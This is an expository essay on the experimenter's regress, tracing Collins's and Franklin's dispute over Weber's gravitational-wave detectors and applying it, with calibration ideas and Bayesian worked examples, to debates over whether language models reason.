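# The experimenter's regress in disputes over whether language models reason or understand

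## The experimenter's regress and how it arises for language models

The experimenter's regress is a circularity in how people judge experiments. A good test gives the right result, but people can't identify good tests by their results while the right result is still unknown. The sociologist Harry Collins described the problem in the 1970s, after following physicists who disagreed over whether a new kind of detector had picked up gravitational waves. A similar difficulty arises in disputes over whether language models reason or understand. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

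One example involves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In 2025 researchers at Apple gave it to reasoning models (language models that developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering) and took the models' failure on tall stacks as a sign that their reasoning was limited. Critics replied that a model might know how to solve the puzzle and still fail to write out the whole answer, which takes at least 1,023 moves for ten discs. If the models had succeeded, a sceptic could have said that they were copying, because the puzzle and a short recipe for solving it appear in textbooks and on countless web pages. Knowing whether the models can reason would help researchers decide whether the puzzle is a good test of reasoning, but they were using the puzzle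 to find out whether the models can reason.

### Weber's detectors

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that massive bodies in violent motion, such as colliding black holes, send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Bartusiak (2000), in *Bars and Measures*, reports a calculation that even the liner Titanic, spinning once a second, would give off less than a million-billion-billionth of a watt as gravitational waves. Before Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, nobody had considered trying to detect them.

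Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar, which a passing wave should set vibrating. Feiten's seminar slides on Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985), *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, explain that crystals turned the vibration into an electrical signal, while a vacuum, a wire suspension and a stack of lead and rubber discs shielded the bar from ordinary disturbances. Since a bar also shakes for other reasons, Weber ran two of them far apart and looked for moments when both signals jumped together. To estimate how many of these coincidences happened by chance, his group shifted one record against the other by between a tenth of a second and a minute and a half, and counted again. A wave would reach both bars at practically the same moment, so coincidences in the shifted records had to be accidental. The evidence for waves was the surplus of coincidences at zero delay.

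In 1969 Weber announced about seven such peaks a day. The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts this at about a thousand times the rate that physicists expected from general relativity, and cosmologists objected that a universe giving off so much energy would soon burn itself up. The claim was still credible enough for other groups to build their own detectors. Six experiments looked for the waves and none found them. Weber criticised all six, and by Feiten's account Weber's critics also found fault with five of them.

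*Detection of gravity waves challenged*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today from December 1974, illustrates the argument. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had run a small detector and found nothing, criticised Weber's handling of data. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had discovered an error in the Maryland group's computer program that alone had created nearly all the coincidences in one four-day tape. The group had also found a surplus of matches between its own antenna and Douglass's without noticing that one clock was set to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, so the "simultaneous" readings were four hours apart. Garwin also suspected selection. His colleague James Levine had taken two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments and chosen for each segment the detection thresholds that gave the most matches at zero delay. This produced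 a surplus of six standard deviations from pure noise, which would normally pass for overwhelming evidence.

Weber answered that the IBM detector was a poor instrument. He wrote that it had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector, that Garwin had overlooked the importance of temperature control, and that it seemed to be one of the two least sensitive of the nine detectors then in operation. Mass does affect sensitivity, but how sensitive a detector needs to be depends on how strong the waves are, which the experiments were supposed to find out. Weber added that the only other group to see a significant number of coincidences, a collaboration between Munich and Frascati, had used similar instruments and bars of the same mass as his. Anyone who already believed in the waves could take this as a sign that such bars work, while others could suspect a fault shared by the bars or by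 the usual way of analysing their output.

### Collins's argument

Collins set out the argument in 1975 and named it ten years later. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) argues that experimenting, like any skill, is partly tacit, meaning that people who have the skill cannot fully write it down. So nobody can certify an experiment by checking it against a list of instructions. The only reliable sign that the experimenters did it properly is that they got the right result. In a controversy, however, the two sides disagree about what the right result is. A scientist whose finding others have failed to repeat can therefore reply that they did the experiment badly and, as Collins says in a summary of the 1975 paper, can keep up that reply almost indefinitely.

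The two sides were arguing about which tests were competent. A competent test would show the thing in question if it were there and would not show it if it were absent. In *Changing Order*, Collins claims that the debate over which experiments were competent and the debate over whether the waves exist are the same debate, so settling one settles the other. He had already concluded in *The seven sexes* (1975) that the physicists were negotiating what would count as replicating Weber's experiment rather than really replicating it.

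Nearly everyone considered the dispute over by about 1975, though Weber never did. According to Collins, most of the null results were ambivalent, because a group that saw nothing might have shown either that there were no waves or only that it lacked skill. Garwin was the first to publish a null result without this ambivalence, and others followed. Collins had also asked the physicists whose work they trusted, and they mentioned the experimenters' honesty and intelligence, the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university, the style in which a group presented its results, and even nationality. He inferred that no set of properly scientific criteria could have decided the matter.

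That inference is the weak part of the argument. Feiten points out that scientists may fall back on reputation and gossip even where good scientific criteria exist, so the fact that they did so does not show that such criteria were missing. Franklin, who argued against Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), thinks the critics' evidence was far better than Weber's. Collins claims less than his opponents sometimes suppose. He denies having said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. By 1981 he had also given up the idea that his studies could prove the physical world to be a social construct. He still held that, in the short term, data do not decide a question as long as competent people are prepared to argue for another reading of them.

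### The laser that made concrete smoke

Collins came to the experimenter's regress through a case in which it does not arise. For his master's thesis he had studied laboratories trying to build the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, a new kind of laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one. The written sources did not mention, for example, that one electrical lead had to be short, as he explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Builders working from a circuit diagram naturally stood a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, and the laser did not work.

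So the TEA laser took plenty of unwritten skill, perhaps as much as Weber's bar, yet no regress followed, because everyone could see whether a laser worked. Its beam was strong enough to make a lump of concrete smoke, as Collins told Jomisko (2013), in *Harry's code*. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, had no idea why, and gave up. This failure counted against the copy, not against TEA lasers. One version's designers supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes, but one laboratory found these shapes impossible to machine. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, and because its laser worked, nobody had to debate whether the rail was a proper electrode.

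In 1972 Collins drove about 7,000 miles around North America to do the same kind of study on gravitational waves. While crossing Nevada near the end of the trip, he realised that the plan had collapsed because he could not tell which detectors were working. He thought he had wasted his grant until, about twenty minutes later, it occurred to him that the physicists could not tell either.

Comparing the two cases gives three conditions for a regress. First, the phenomenon has to be new or disputed, so that there is no uncontested instance of it. Second, the test has to take enough skill or judgement that inspecting the procedure does not show whether it was sound. Third, people have to disagree about which outcome a sound test would give. The laser met the second condition but not the third. Whether a field meets these conditions can also change. On 14 September 2015 a much larger kind of detector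 registered a gravitational wave that nearly all physicists came to accept, and Collins remarks that it will now be possible to judge experiments in this field by their outcomes. Physicists who build a detector today are closer to the position of the laser builders.

### Two older problems that resemble it

Well before Collins, philosophers had described the theory-ladenness of observation, meaning that what counts as an observation, or as a relevant one, depends on theory the observer already holds. Norwood Hanson called seeing a "theory laden" undertaking in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn emphasized the idea a few years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes the usual examples. In psychology experiments, people who were briefly shown a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle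 watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest, whereas Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

Theory-laden observation need not be circular. When Robert Millikan set out to measure the charge of the electron, he assumed that all electrons carry the same charge, but his experiment could have contradicted that assumption. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about whether oxygen exists, but they still read the same water levels off the same kind of tube. Weber and his critics had even more in common, since they shared the same physics and laboratories exchanged data tapes, but they disagreed about whose apparatus and analysis to trust. A regress can therefore arise between people who hold all the same theories, and observation is theory-laden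 even where everybody trusts the instruments.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made a different point early in the twentieth century, that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples in *Physical Theory and Experiment* comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce light and dark bands. None appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using potential energy instead. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one.

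Philosophers call these additional assumptions auxiliary. A test of a language model needs them too, for instance that the instructions were clear and that the model had room to write out its answer. Duhem's point holds for every test in physics, including the smoking concrete, but it doesn't create a circle by itself, because a researcher can often check an auxiliary assumption separately. That check also rests on assumptions, but these may be ones nobody in the dispute doubts. The regress is a special, worse case in which the doubtful assumption is that the test was competent, and the only evidence about its competence is the result.

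### Success and failure in language models

In these works, Collins takes his examples mostly from physics and does not apply the argument to language models. Two of the conditions carry over easily. There is no earlier machine of this kind that everyone agrees can understand, and people disagree about how such a machine would do on a good test. The condition about skill carries over less directly. Anyone with access to the same model can put the same questions to it and will usually get much the same spread of answers, so it is harder to complain that the second experimenter botched the experiment. The skill lies in designing the test, which means choosing and wording the questions, deciding how much the model may write, and fixing what counts as correct. Researchers who test language models are therefore more likely to ask whether an experiment was the right one than whether the other laboratory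 did it properly, as Collins's physicists asked.

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare one model with another. The score measures performance, what a system does on a given occasion, while claims about reasoning or understanding concern competence, what the system is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous in the 1960s, applying it to speakers who know their language but still stumble over sentences. Performance can understate competence, as when a tired accountant gets a sum wrong that she knows how to do, or overstate it, as when a pupil who has seen the answer sheet gets a sum right that he doesn't know how to do.

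The regress applies to both successes and failures. When a model succeeds, a doubter can attribute the success to contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions or close variants of them, or to a shortcut, a way of getting right answers without using the capacity the test is meant to measure. For example, a model can score well on a multiple-choice test by picking the longest option if that option is usually correct. When a model fails, a defender can blame an auxiliary demand, something the task requires besides the capacity in question, such as counting letters or writing a thousand moves without a slip. Similarly, Weber's critics attributed his positive results to faulty processing and selection, and he attributed their negative results to insensitive detectors.

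These explanations are all legitimate. Training data do contain test questions, and models do fail some tasks for irrelevant reasons. The problem arises when someone alleges contamination only because the model succeeded, or an unfair demand only because it failed. Two people who reason this way can read the same hundred results and both become more confident, one in the model's abilities and the other in its limits. Finding the question in the training data is a different kind of evidence, because it holds regardless of what one thinks about the model. The same is true of finding that the model also fails when it only has to copy out a finished list of the same length.

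The problem is a regress as well as a circle because the obvious remedy is another test. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has memorised the Tower of Hanoi and rewrites the puzzle as a story about crates and warehouses. If the model then fails, its defenders may say that the story was confusing, and if it succeeds, doubters may say that the story was too close to the original. To settle this, the researcher would need a test of whether the story was confusing, or of how close is too close, and both sides could dispute the result in the same way. The series has to go on unless the two sides reach a check that both trust for reasons other than its result.

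### Mistakes and quarrels over words

Many arguments about tests are not regresses. Some concern ordinary mistakes, which people can find without knowing whether the disputed capacity or phenomenon exists. The clearest case is Weber's time-zone error. People could see that two clocks were four hours apart without taking a view on gravitational waves, and by Garwin's account Weber agreed that they were. With language models, the equivalent would be an error in the answer key, a puzzle with no solution, or a scoring program that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Once someone points out such a mistake, both sides have reason to accept the correction, whichever side it helps.

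Other arguments are about the meaning of "reason" or "understand". Two people might agree on everything a model has done so far and expect the same results from it on any possible test, yet one might still refuse to say it understands, because she takes understanding to require conscious experience or some acquaintance with the things words stand for. A better test would not help them, since they would both expect the same result. They need to explain to each other what they mean. Weber and Garwin had very little of this problem, because they meant the same thing by a gravitational wave.

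A dispute is a real regress when the parties mean the same thing, expect different results, have no outstanding mistake to correct, and can find no reason to trust or distrust the test apart from its result. Actual disputes seldom meet all these conditions. The dispute over Weber's experiment, for example, continued even though both sides agreed that his group's program contained an error. Weber maintained that the corrected tape still gave eight events a day, in line with what he had published, and he called computing errors "an important factor in the politics but not in the physics" of his experiment.

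For language models, the question of what the words mean is harder to separate from the question of how good the test is than it was for gravitational waves. Someone who thinks reasoning includes carrying out a procedure reliably at any length will count writing out the 1,023 moves as part of the capacity under test, while someone who thinks reasoning is working out which procedure to follow will count it as an auxiliary demand. They have not yet agreed on what the puzzle is supposed to test, though they may appear to be caught in a regress over whether it is a fair test.

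## Whether calibration ends the regress: Franklin against Collins

Calibration means trying a test on a case with a known answer before trusting it on the disputed case. A shopkeeper who doubts a scale puts a one-kilogram weight on it. If physicists could do the same with a gravitational-wave detector, they would have a reason to trust or distrust it that did not depend on whether it found gravitational waves, and this would end the regress. Allan Franklin believes Weber's critics did this. Harry Collins believes their calibration counted for as much as it did only because Weber accepted it.

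### How physicists vouch for an experiment

Franklin's case rests on a list of strategies that physicists use to tell real effects from ones the apparatus produces. He sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), starting with calibration. Experimenters can test a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths, on hydrogen, which emits a well-known set of wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the instrument gets these wrong, nobody should trust it on an unknown substance. Experimenters can also check that the instrument detects a disturbance they know is present. Chemists measuring infrared spectra sometimes had to mix the sample with oil, and it was reassuring to see the oil's spectrum on top of the sample's, as expected.

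Physicists also rule out other explanations one by one, rely on well-confirmed theories of the apparatus or the phenomenon, and use statistics. In the 1960s particle physicists usually accepted a bump on a graph as a new particle if it stood three standard deviations above the background, which happens by chance 0.27% of the time at any one place on the graph. They raised the threshold to four after someone pointed out that, with so many graphs plotted each year, a few such bumps were bound to appear. Franklin takes two more strategies from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Experimenters can interfere with an object to see whether the reading changes as it should, and they can observe the object with instruments that work on different principles. In *The Epistemology of Experiment*, a talk at the particle physics laboratory CERN, Franklin (2018) adds blind analysis, in which analysts fix their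 procedure before they see its result. He does not regard the strategies as rules, and he accepts that no combination of them guarantees a correct result.

One strategy uses the results themselves to argue that they are valid. Although this looks circular, a result can support the instrument if it has a structure that no likely fault would create. Franklin's example is Galileo's discovery of moons around Jupiter. A primitive telescope might well produce spurious spots of light, but it would hardly produce spots that go into eclipse and obey Kepler's third law, which relates the size of each orbit to the time it takes.

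For a while Weber had evidence of this kind. Over seven months his signals were strongest when the bar's most sensitive axis pointed towards the centre of the galaxy, and they did not follow the local time of day. Zuppone's doctoral thesis *The Experimenters' Regress* (2018), which largely sides with Franklin, quotes James Levine's view that this probably convinced many of the other experimenters to join the search. But the Earth hardly absorbs gravitational waves, so a source at the galactic centre should have caused a peak every twelve hours, once from above and once from below. Weber had found one every twenty-four hours, and the pattern later disappeared.

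### What the injected pulses showed

Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars, and their detectors registered the pulses. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis.

A bar always vibrates slightly from its own heat, and a passing wave may change both the size of the vibration and its phase, the point the bar has reached in its swing. The critics' linear algorithm used both, while Weber's nonlinear one used only the size. Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at finding the short pulses that most physicists expected, but he preferred his own because it gave a stronger signal from his data. This is an example of the regress, because he was judging the method by whether it found the waves.

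The critics ran their own data through both algorithms and found nothing with either. Weber inferred that the real pulses must be longer than everyone expected, which would favour his algorithm. Ronald Drever, a physicist at Glasgow, had already looked for longer pulses without finding any.

Drever's group also tested another of Weber's defences. Weber had suggested in 1970 that a bar might store energy and release it when a wave passed, which would make it far more sensitive than the usual calculations implied. Franklin describes two tests that the group published in 1973. They injected pulses too weak for the detector to register, to see whether stored energy would amplify them, and in two months none became detectable. They also injected a train of five equal pulses strong enough to register. If the first pulses had used up some of the stored energy, they should have come out larger than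 the last, but the physicists saw no significant change. Weber had proposed a specific mechanism, which the group could test without knowing whether any gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. But they had to assume that an injected pulse would release the stored energy if a gravitational wave would.

Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement, and the evidence up to 1975 supports him, but later events fit his account less well. In 1976 Weber's group answered the charge that he had tuned his detection thresholds to get a signal. They showed that a surplus of coincidences persisted over a wide range of thresholds. The surplus was at least 2.1 standard deviations throughout and more than four over part of the range. Franklin reports that nobody tried to answer this, which he takes as a sign that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Physicists had good reasons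 for their low opinion of Weber's work, but by then they were relying on that opinion instead of examining his new evidence, much as Collins says they do.

### The assumption Weber could have refused

Collins held in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration need not have settled the dispute, and he replied to Franklin's criticism in 1994. The critics injected small electrostatic pulses as a surrogate for gravitational waves, so they had to assume that a bar responds to both in the same way. Nobody could check this by comparing the two, because nobody had a gravitational wave to compare. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the calibration.

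A determined critic could have rejected even a more lifelike surrogate. Weber's collaborator Sinsky had built a rotating device that acted on the bar through gravity instead of electricity, and Zuppone mentions it as a reason not to say flatly that Weber's detector lacked calibration. Other groups made rotating dumbbells for the same purpose. But at close range, such devices act on the bar through the ordinary, changing pull of a nearby mass, and a critic can deny that this resembles a wave from a distant star. Collins adds that a theory Weber published in 1984 seems to rule out such devices as surrogates.

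Sometimes it is right to refuse a calibration. In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, Boyd discusses a 1660s dispute between Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens, who had built an air pump to rival Boyle's. When Huygens put a water barometer in the pump and drew out the air, ordinary water fell down the tube, as he expected, because less air was pressing it up. But when he first removed the dissolved air from the water, it stayed where it was. Huygens came to treat the second result as the mark of a good pump. Boyle suspected that the pump still contained air and suggested that Huygens check with a gauge.

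In 1663 Boyle saw the effect himself in London and still thought that enough air might remain to hold up three or four feet of water. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer treat the episode as a case of the experimenter's regress, in which Boyle was protecting his theory and his instrument. Boyd thinks Boyle was being sensibly cautious, since his own pumps leaked constantly. Michael Nauenberg, who repeated the experiment for a 2015 article, estimated that pumps of that period left more than 15% of normal air pressure, enough to support about five feet of water.

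So a critic who says that the known case is unlike the disputed one may be dodging the evidence or may be right. It helps to ask whether the critic has named a difference that somebody could look for. Boyle had, and so had Weber when he suggested longer pulses and stored energy. Rejecting electrostatic pulses without explaining how waves differ from them would have been logically permissible but much weaker.

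Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not typical. He argues that in most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and that where it isn't, physicists put considerable effort into checking it. Collins, in a 2016 passage that Zuppone quotes, asks readers to agree only that such a regress "could have happened, not that it did happen". The physicists could have had good reasons even if those reasons could not have compelled a determined opponent. Franklin and Collins still disagree about whether the good reasons explain why nearly everyone except Weber stopped arguing.

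### An ancient problem and a modern collider

Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that the debate repeats an ancient one about scepticism. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who lived around AD 200, asked how people could establish a standard of truth. To pick the right standard, they would need one they already agreed on, and then another to justify that one. Floridi, in *The Problem of the Justification of a Theory of Knowledge*, traces the problem from Sextus through Montaigne to the twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who called it the problem of the criterion. Godin and Gingras recommend the answer of the "mitigated" sceptics, who gave up on certainty but kept arguing. On this view, scientists can weigh reasons and reach agreement without a standard that proves itself.

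Collins responded, in another 2016 remark that Zuppone quotes, that the regress does have forerunners but that they predate controlled experiments. He has a point, because Sextus's argument applies to a kitchen scale as much as to Weber's bar, whereas Collins's applies only when experimenters have nothing undisputed to calibrate on. But a narrower problem doesn't need a stronger remedy, so if people can settle other questions by argument without first refuting Sextus, they may be able to settle this kind too. In practice, according to Boyd, physicists rely on earlier procedures for each calibration and end the series by tentatively adopting some assumptions, which later results may force them to revise.

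Franklin treats calibration as something physicists can do independently of the result, but the philosopher Slobodan Perović has shown that this is not always so. His example, which Zuppone summarises, is the measurement of the top quark's mass at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists smash protons together. The top quark is a very heavy particle that decays almost at once, usually leaving a bottom quark among the products. To measure its mass precisely, physicists need to recognise the debris of bottom quarks, a task called b-tagging. But they improve their b-tagging by studying the top quarks they have reconstructed, so the calibration and the measurement depend on each other.

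Perović denies that this leads to the experimenter's regress, because the physicists also check both procedures against accepted values and theories, including quantum field theory. Two procedures can safely support each other when so much else constrains them. Researchers who test language models have far less accepted theory to rely on. Physicists can calculate how a top quark should decay, but nobody can calculate from agreed principles what score a system that reasons should get.

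### The detection of 2015

In the decades after Weber, physicists with more sensitive instruments claimed about half a dozen more times to have seen gravitational waves, and the field rejected every claim. The detectors that eventually succeeded were interferometers, which register changes of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter in arms four kilometres long. The teams rehearsed for a detection twice, in exercises known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog. Each time, someone secretly put a fake signal into the detectors, and the scientists had to decide whether it was real. Unlike the pulses of the 1970s, this tested the analysts' judgement as well as the machine. Collins, who watched both exercises, reports that the data alone did not determine the scientists' conclusions. Their analysis relied on assumptions and customary procedures that no calculation could prove, and they had to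 agree on what the signal meant.

When the real signal arrived in 2015, Collins read about it in the scientists' emails and took it for another false alarm. By that Thursday he had decided it was "the real thing" and had started writing a book about it. He admits that this fits poorly with what he calls methodological relativism, a rule he has followed since 1981. Under this rule, a sociologist explaining why scientists believe something may not answer "because it is true", since that would cut the inquiry short. He still follows the rule, and says the sociologist's job is now to explain why nobody in the mainstream doubts this detection after doubting all the earlier ones.

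The detection ended the regress for the field, as Collins accepts, but it did not vindicate Weber, whose instruments had been much less sensitive. It did not refute Collins either. His claim covers only disputes in which competent people still argue for another reading of the data, and hardly anyone did in 2015. This limit protects his view but also weakens it, because it is hard to think of a detection that would have counted against it.

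### Calibrating a test of reasoning

Franklin, Collins and Perović write about physics, and applying their argument to language models goes beyond what they claim. To calibrate a test of reasoning in the same way, researchers would want a known positive, a system that everyone agrees can reason, and a known negative, one that everyone agrees cannot. They would also want a signal that they could inject into a system in a known amount and that the test should detect. Each requires a similarity assumption, like the assumption that a bar responds to an electrostatic push as it would to a gravitational wave.

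Suppose the test consists of 200 logic puzzles. Human beings are the obvious known positive. If adults who reason well in their daily work solve only 40% of the puzzles, something besides reasoning is probably holding them back, perhaps ambiguous wording, and the researchers should repair the test before giving it to a model. If the adults solve 95%, a model's failure is stronger evidence that it can't reason. The similarity assumption is that the puzzles demand the same things of a person and a model. A defender of the model could reject this assumption because the people had pencil and paper while the model had to answer at once. A sceptic could object that a high score is good evidence that a person can reason partly because people can't memorise millions of web pages, whereas a model may have reached the same score in a way that no human could.

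Small programs of known design make good known negatives. One could store old puzzles with their answers and respond to a new puzzle with the answer to the old one that shares the most words with it. Another could always choose the longest option. Hardly anyone would say that these programs reason, so if either scores 80%, the same score from a language model is poor evidence that the model reasons. This check is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it is less informative when the programs fail, because that rules out only two shortcuts. To conclude that a model that passes is reasoning, researchers must assume that any shortcut it might use resembles the ones they programmed. A sceptic can reasonably object that a model with billions of adjustable numbers may have learned shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

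Programs are less convincing as known positives. A theorem prover, which derives conclusions by applying the rules of logic step by step, could solve all 200 puzzles once somebody had translated them into its notation. Some people would deny that it reasons, and their disagreement would be about the word. The prover is more useful for a narrower question, whether the test can distinguish a system that works answers out from one that recalls them, since its designers know that it works them out. Here the assumption is that a language model that works things out would produce a similar pattern of answers. A defender could refuse this too, because a prover never slips, while a model might follow the right rules and still make mistakes, as people do. (Researchers also use models of known design to check their methods for looking inside a network.)

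The nearest equivalent to the critics' pulses is a model that researchers have deliberately trained on the answers. They could take two copies of a model that solves half the puzzles, train one copy on 100 of them with the solutions, and leave the other alone. If the trained copy then solves 95 of those 100 but still only about half of the rest, the researchers know that memory can produce a high score on this test and how large its effect is. They can show the model the answers once, ten times or a hundred times, as a physicist varies the energy of a pulse. They can also use the trained copy to test a remedy, such as rewording the puzzles. If it still solves 95 of the 100, the rewording was not enough to stop it from relying on memory.

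The similarity assumption here is that deliberate, concentrated exposure to the answers resembles accidental exposure, in which a puzzle may appear only twice among billions of pages, once in another language. A sceptic might say that scattered exposure produces something more flexible than rote memory, which a check calibrated on rote memory would miss. Researchers could also inject a skill instead of answers, by teaching one copy of the model a rule in a newly invented notation and testing whether its score rises on puzzles that need the rule. They would then have to assume that one newly taught rule resembles the general ability in dispute, which is harder to accept.

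Researchers who meet such a refusal have an advantage over Weber's critics, who could not make a gravitational wave. If a sceptic says that scattered exposure is different, the researchers can train a new model with the puzzles scattered thinly through its data, some of them paraphrased or translated, and repeat the check. This would be expensive with a very large model but is feasible with a small one, if they assume that small models memorise in the same way as large ones. But they cannot make a language model that both sides already agree can reason. It is therefore easier to show by calibration that a test catches a particular shortcut than to show that a model that passes is reasoning.

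## What a test score can show: probability and construct validity

A test result should change people's minds only as far as they trust the test, and probability theory can quantify this. Suppose a language model fails a reasoning test. Let H be the claim that the model can reason, A the claim that the test is competent, and F the failure. As an illustration, suppose a model that can reason has a 0.1 chance of failing a competent test, because even good reasoners make mistakes, and a 0.9 chance of failing an incompetent one that requires, say, an absurdly long answer. A model that can't reason has a 0.95 chance of failing either way. Suppose also that H and A are independent before the test, so learning only that the test is competent would not change the probability that the model can reason.

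### Two people see the same failure

An optimist starts with a probability of 0.8 for H and 0.4 for A, and a sceptic starts with 0.2 for H and 0.9 for A. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives what each should believe after the failure. The new probability of each of the four possible cases is its starting probability times the chance of failure in that case, divided by the sum of these products for all four cases.

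| Case | Chance of failure | Optimist: start | Optimist: start × chance | Sceptic: start | Sceptic: start × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can reason, competent test | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Can reason, incompetent test | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.432 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Can't reason, competent test | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.72 | 0.684 |
| Can't reason, incompetent test | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.08 | 0.076 |
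| Total | | 1 | 0.654 | 1 | 0.796 |

For the optimist, the two cases in which the model can reason contribute 0.464 of the total of 0.654, so her probability for H falls from 0.8 to 0.71. The two cases with a competent test contribute 0.108, so her probability for A falls from 0.4 to 0.17. The sceptic's probability for H falls from 0.2 to 0.05, while his probability for A hardly changes, from 0.9 to 0.88. Both have revised their beliefs correctly on the same evidence, yet the gap between their probabilities for H has grown from 0.60 to 0.66.

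H and A are also no longer independent. If the optimist now learned that the model could reason, she would put the chance that the test was competent at 7% (0.032 out of 0.464). If she learned that it couldn't, she would put it at 40%. This is a probabilistic version of Collins's claim that arguing about the test and arguing about the phenomenon are the same debate, although in the example they become the same only after the result is known.

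More failures of the same kind would not help much. A second failure, on a test that shares whatever flaw the first one has, would take the optimist only from 0.71 to 0.68. A check on the test itself does far more. Suppose that, before the model sits the test, some check persuades both people that A has a probability of 0.95. The failure then takes the optimist from 0.8 to 0.37:

0.8 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.112

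0.112 / (0.112 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.37

The sceptic ends at 0.04, so the gap between them has shrunk to about a third of its original size. The order of the check and the failure makes no difference to these results, provided that the check's outcome depends only on whether the test is competent. If the check went the other way and left both with 0.05 for A, the failure would leave them at 0.78 and 0.18, about as far apart as they began. That seems right, since a bad test shouldn't settle anything. So the two move closer because they have independent evidence that the test is good.

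The same arithmetic applies when a model passes, except that the worry is now that the test has a shortcut. Suppose a model that can reason passes with probability 0.9, while one that can't passes with probability 0.05 if the test has no shortcut and 0.85 if it has one. A sceptic starts with a probability of 0.2 for H and 0.4 that the test has no shortcut. When the model passes, his probability for H rises only to 0.30, and his probability that the test has no shortcut falls to 0.15. If a check had first raised his probability that the test has no shortcut to 0.95, the same pass would have raised his probability for H to 0.71.

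### Where the starting numbers come from

Bayes' theorem specifies how to revise starting probabilities but not which ones to start with. An optimist who starts by giving A almost no chance can remain optimistic after any number of failures without violating the theorem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) raises a related objection to the usual way of using probability to solve Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. It argues that the usual solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and it offers a different one.

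When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame an auxiliary assumption. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory but gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. Astronomers looked where he told them to and found Neptune. But Gershman (2019) points out that the same method later misled him. Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, and died convinced that it existed. Many astronomers reported seeing it, but Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Astronomers could not tell from the failed predictions alone that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. They had to look for the planets, and the sightings of Vulcan suggest that even this check can go wrong when people know what they are supposed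 to find.

A check can also fail to be independent in a less obvious way, when the theory that supports an instrument is related to the hypothesis being tested. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann study an instrument whose reports are either always true or random. If a theory unrelated to the hypothesis makes the instrument more likely to be reliable, a positive report always supports the hypothesis more strongly than it would without the theory. If the theory and the hypothesis tend to be true together, a positive report can support the hypothesis less strongly than it would without the theory.

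In a simple example using their equations, a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 40% of the time. If the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, a positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.78. Suppose an expert then supplies a theory that raises the instrument's overall chance of being reliable to 55%, but makes it 80% if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false. The same report now raises the hypothesis's probability only to 0.76. A false alarm requires both an unreliable instrument and a false hypothesis, and the expert's theory makes that combination more likely. For hypotheses that start out improbable, a theory that links the instrument's reliability to the hypothesis can instead strengthen the support from a positive report. Someone who trusts a reasoning test because of a theory that language models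 think much as people do should therefore be careful about how much that trust adds to the evidence.

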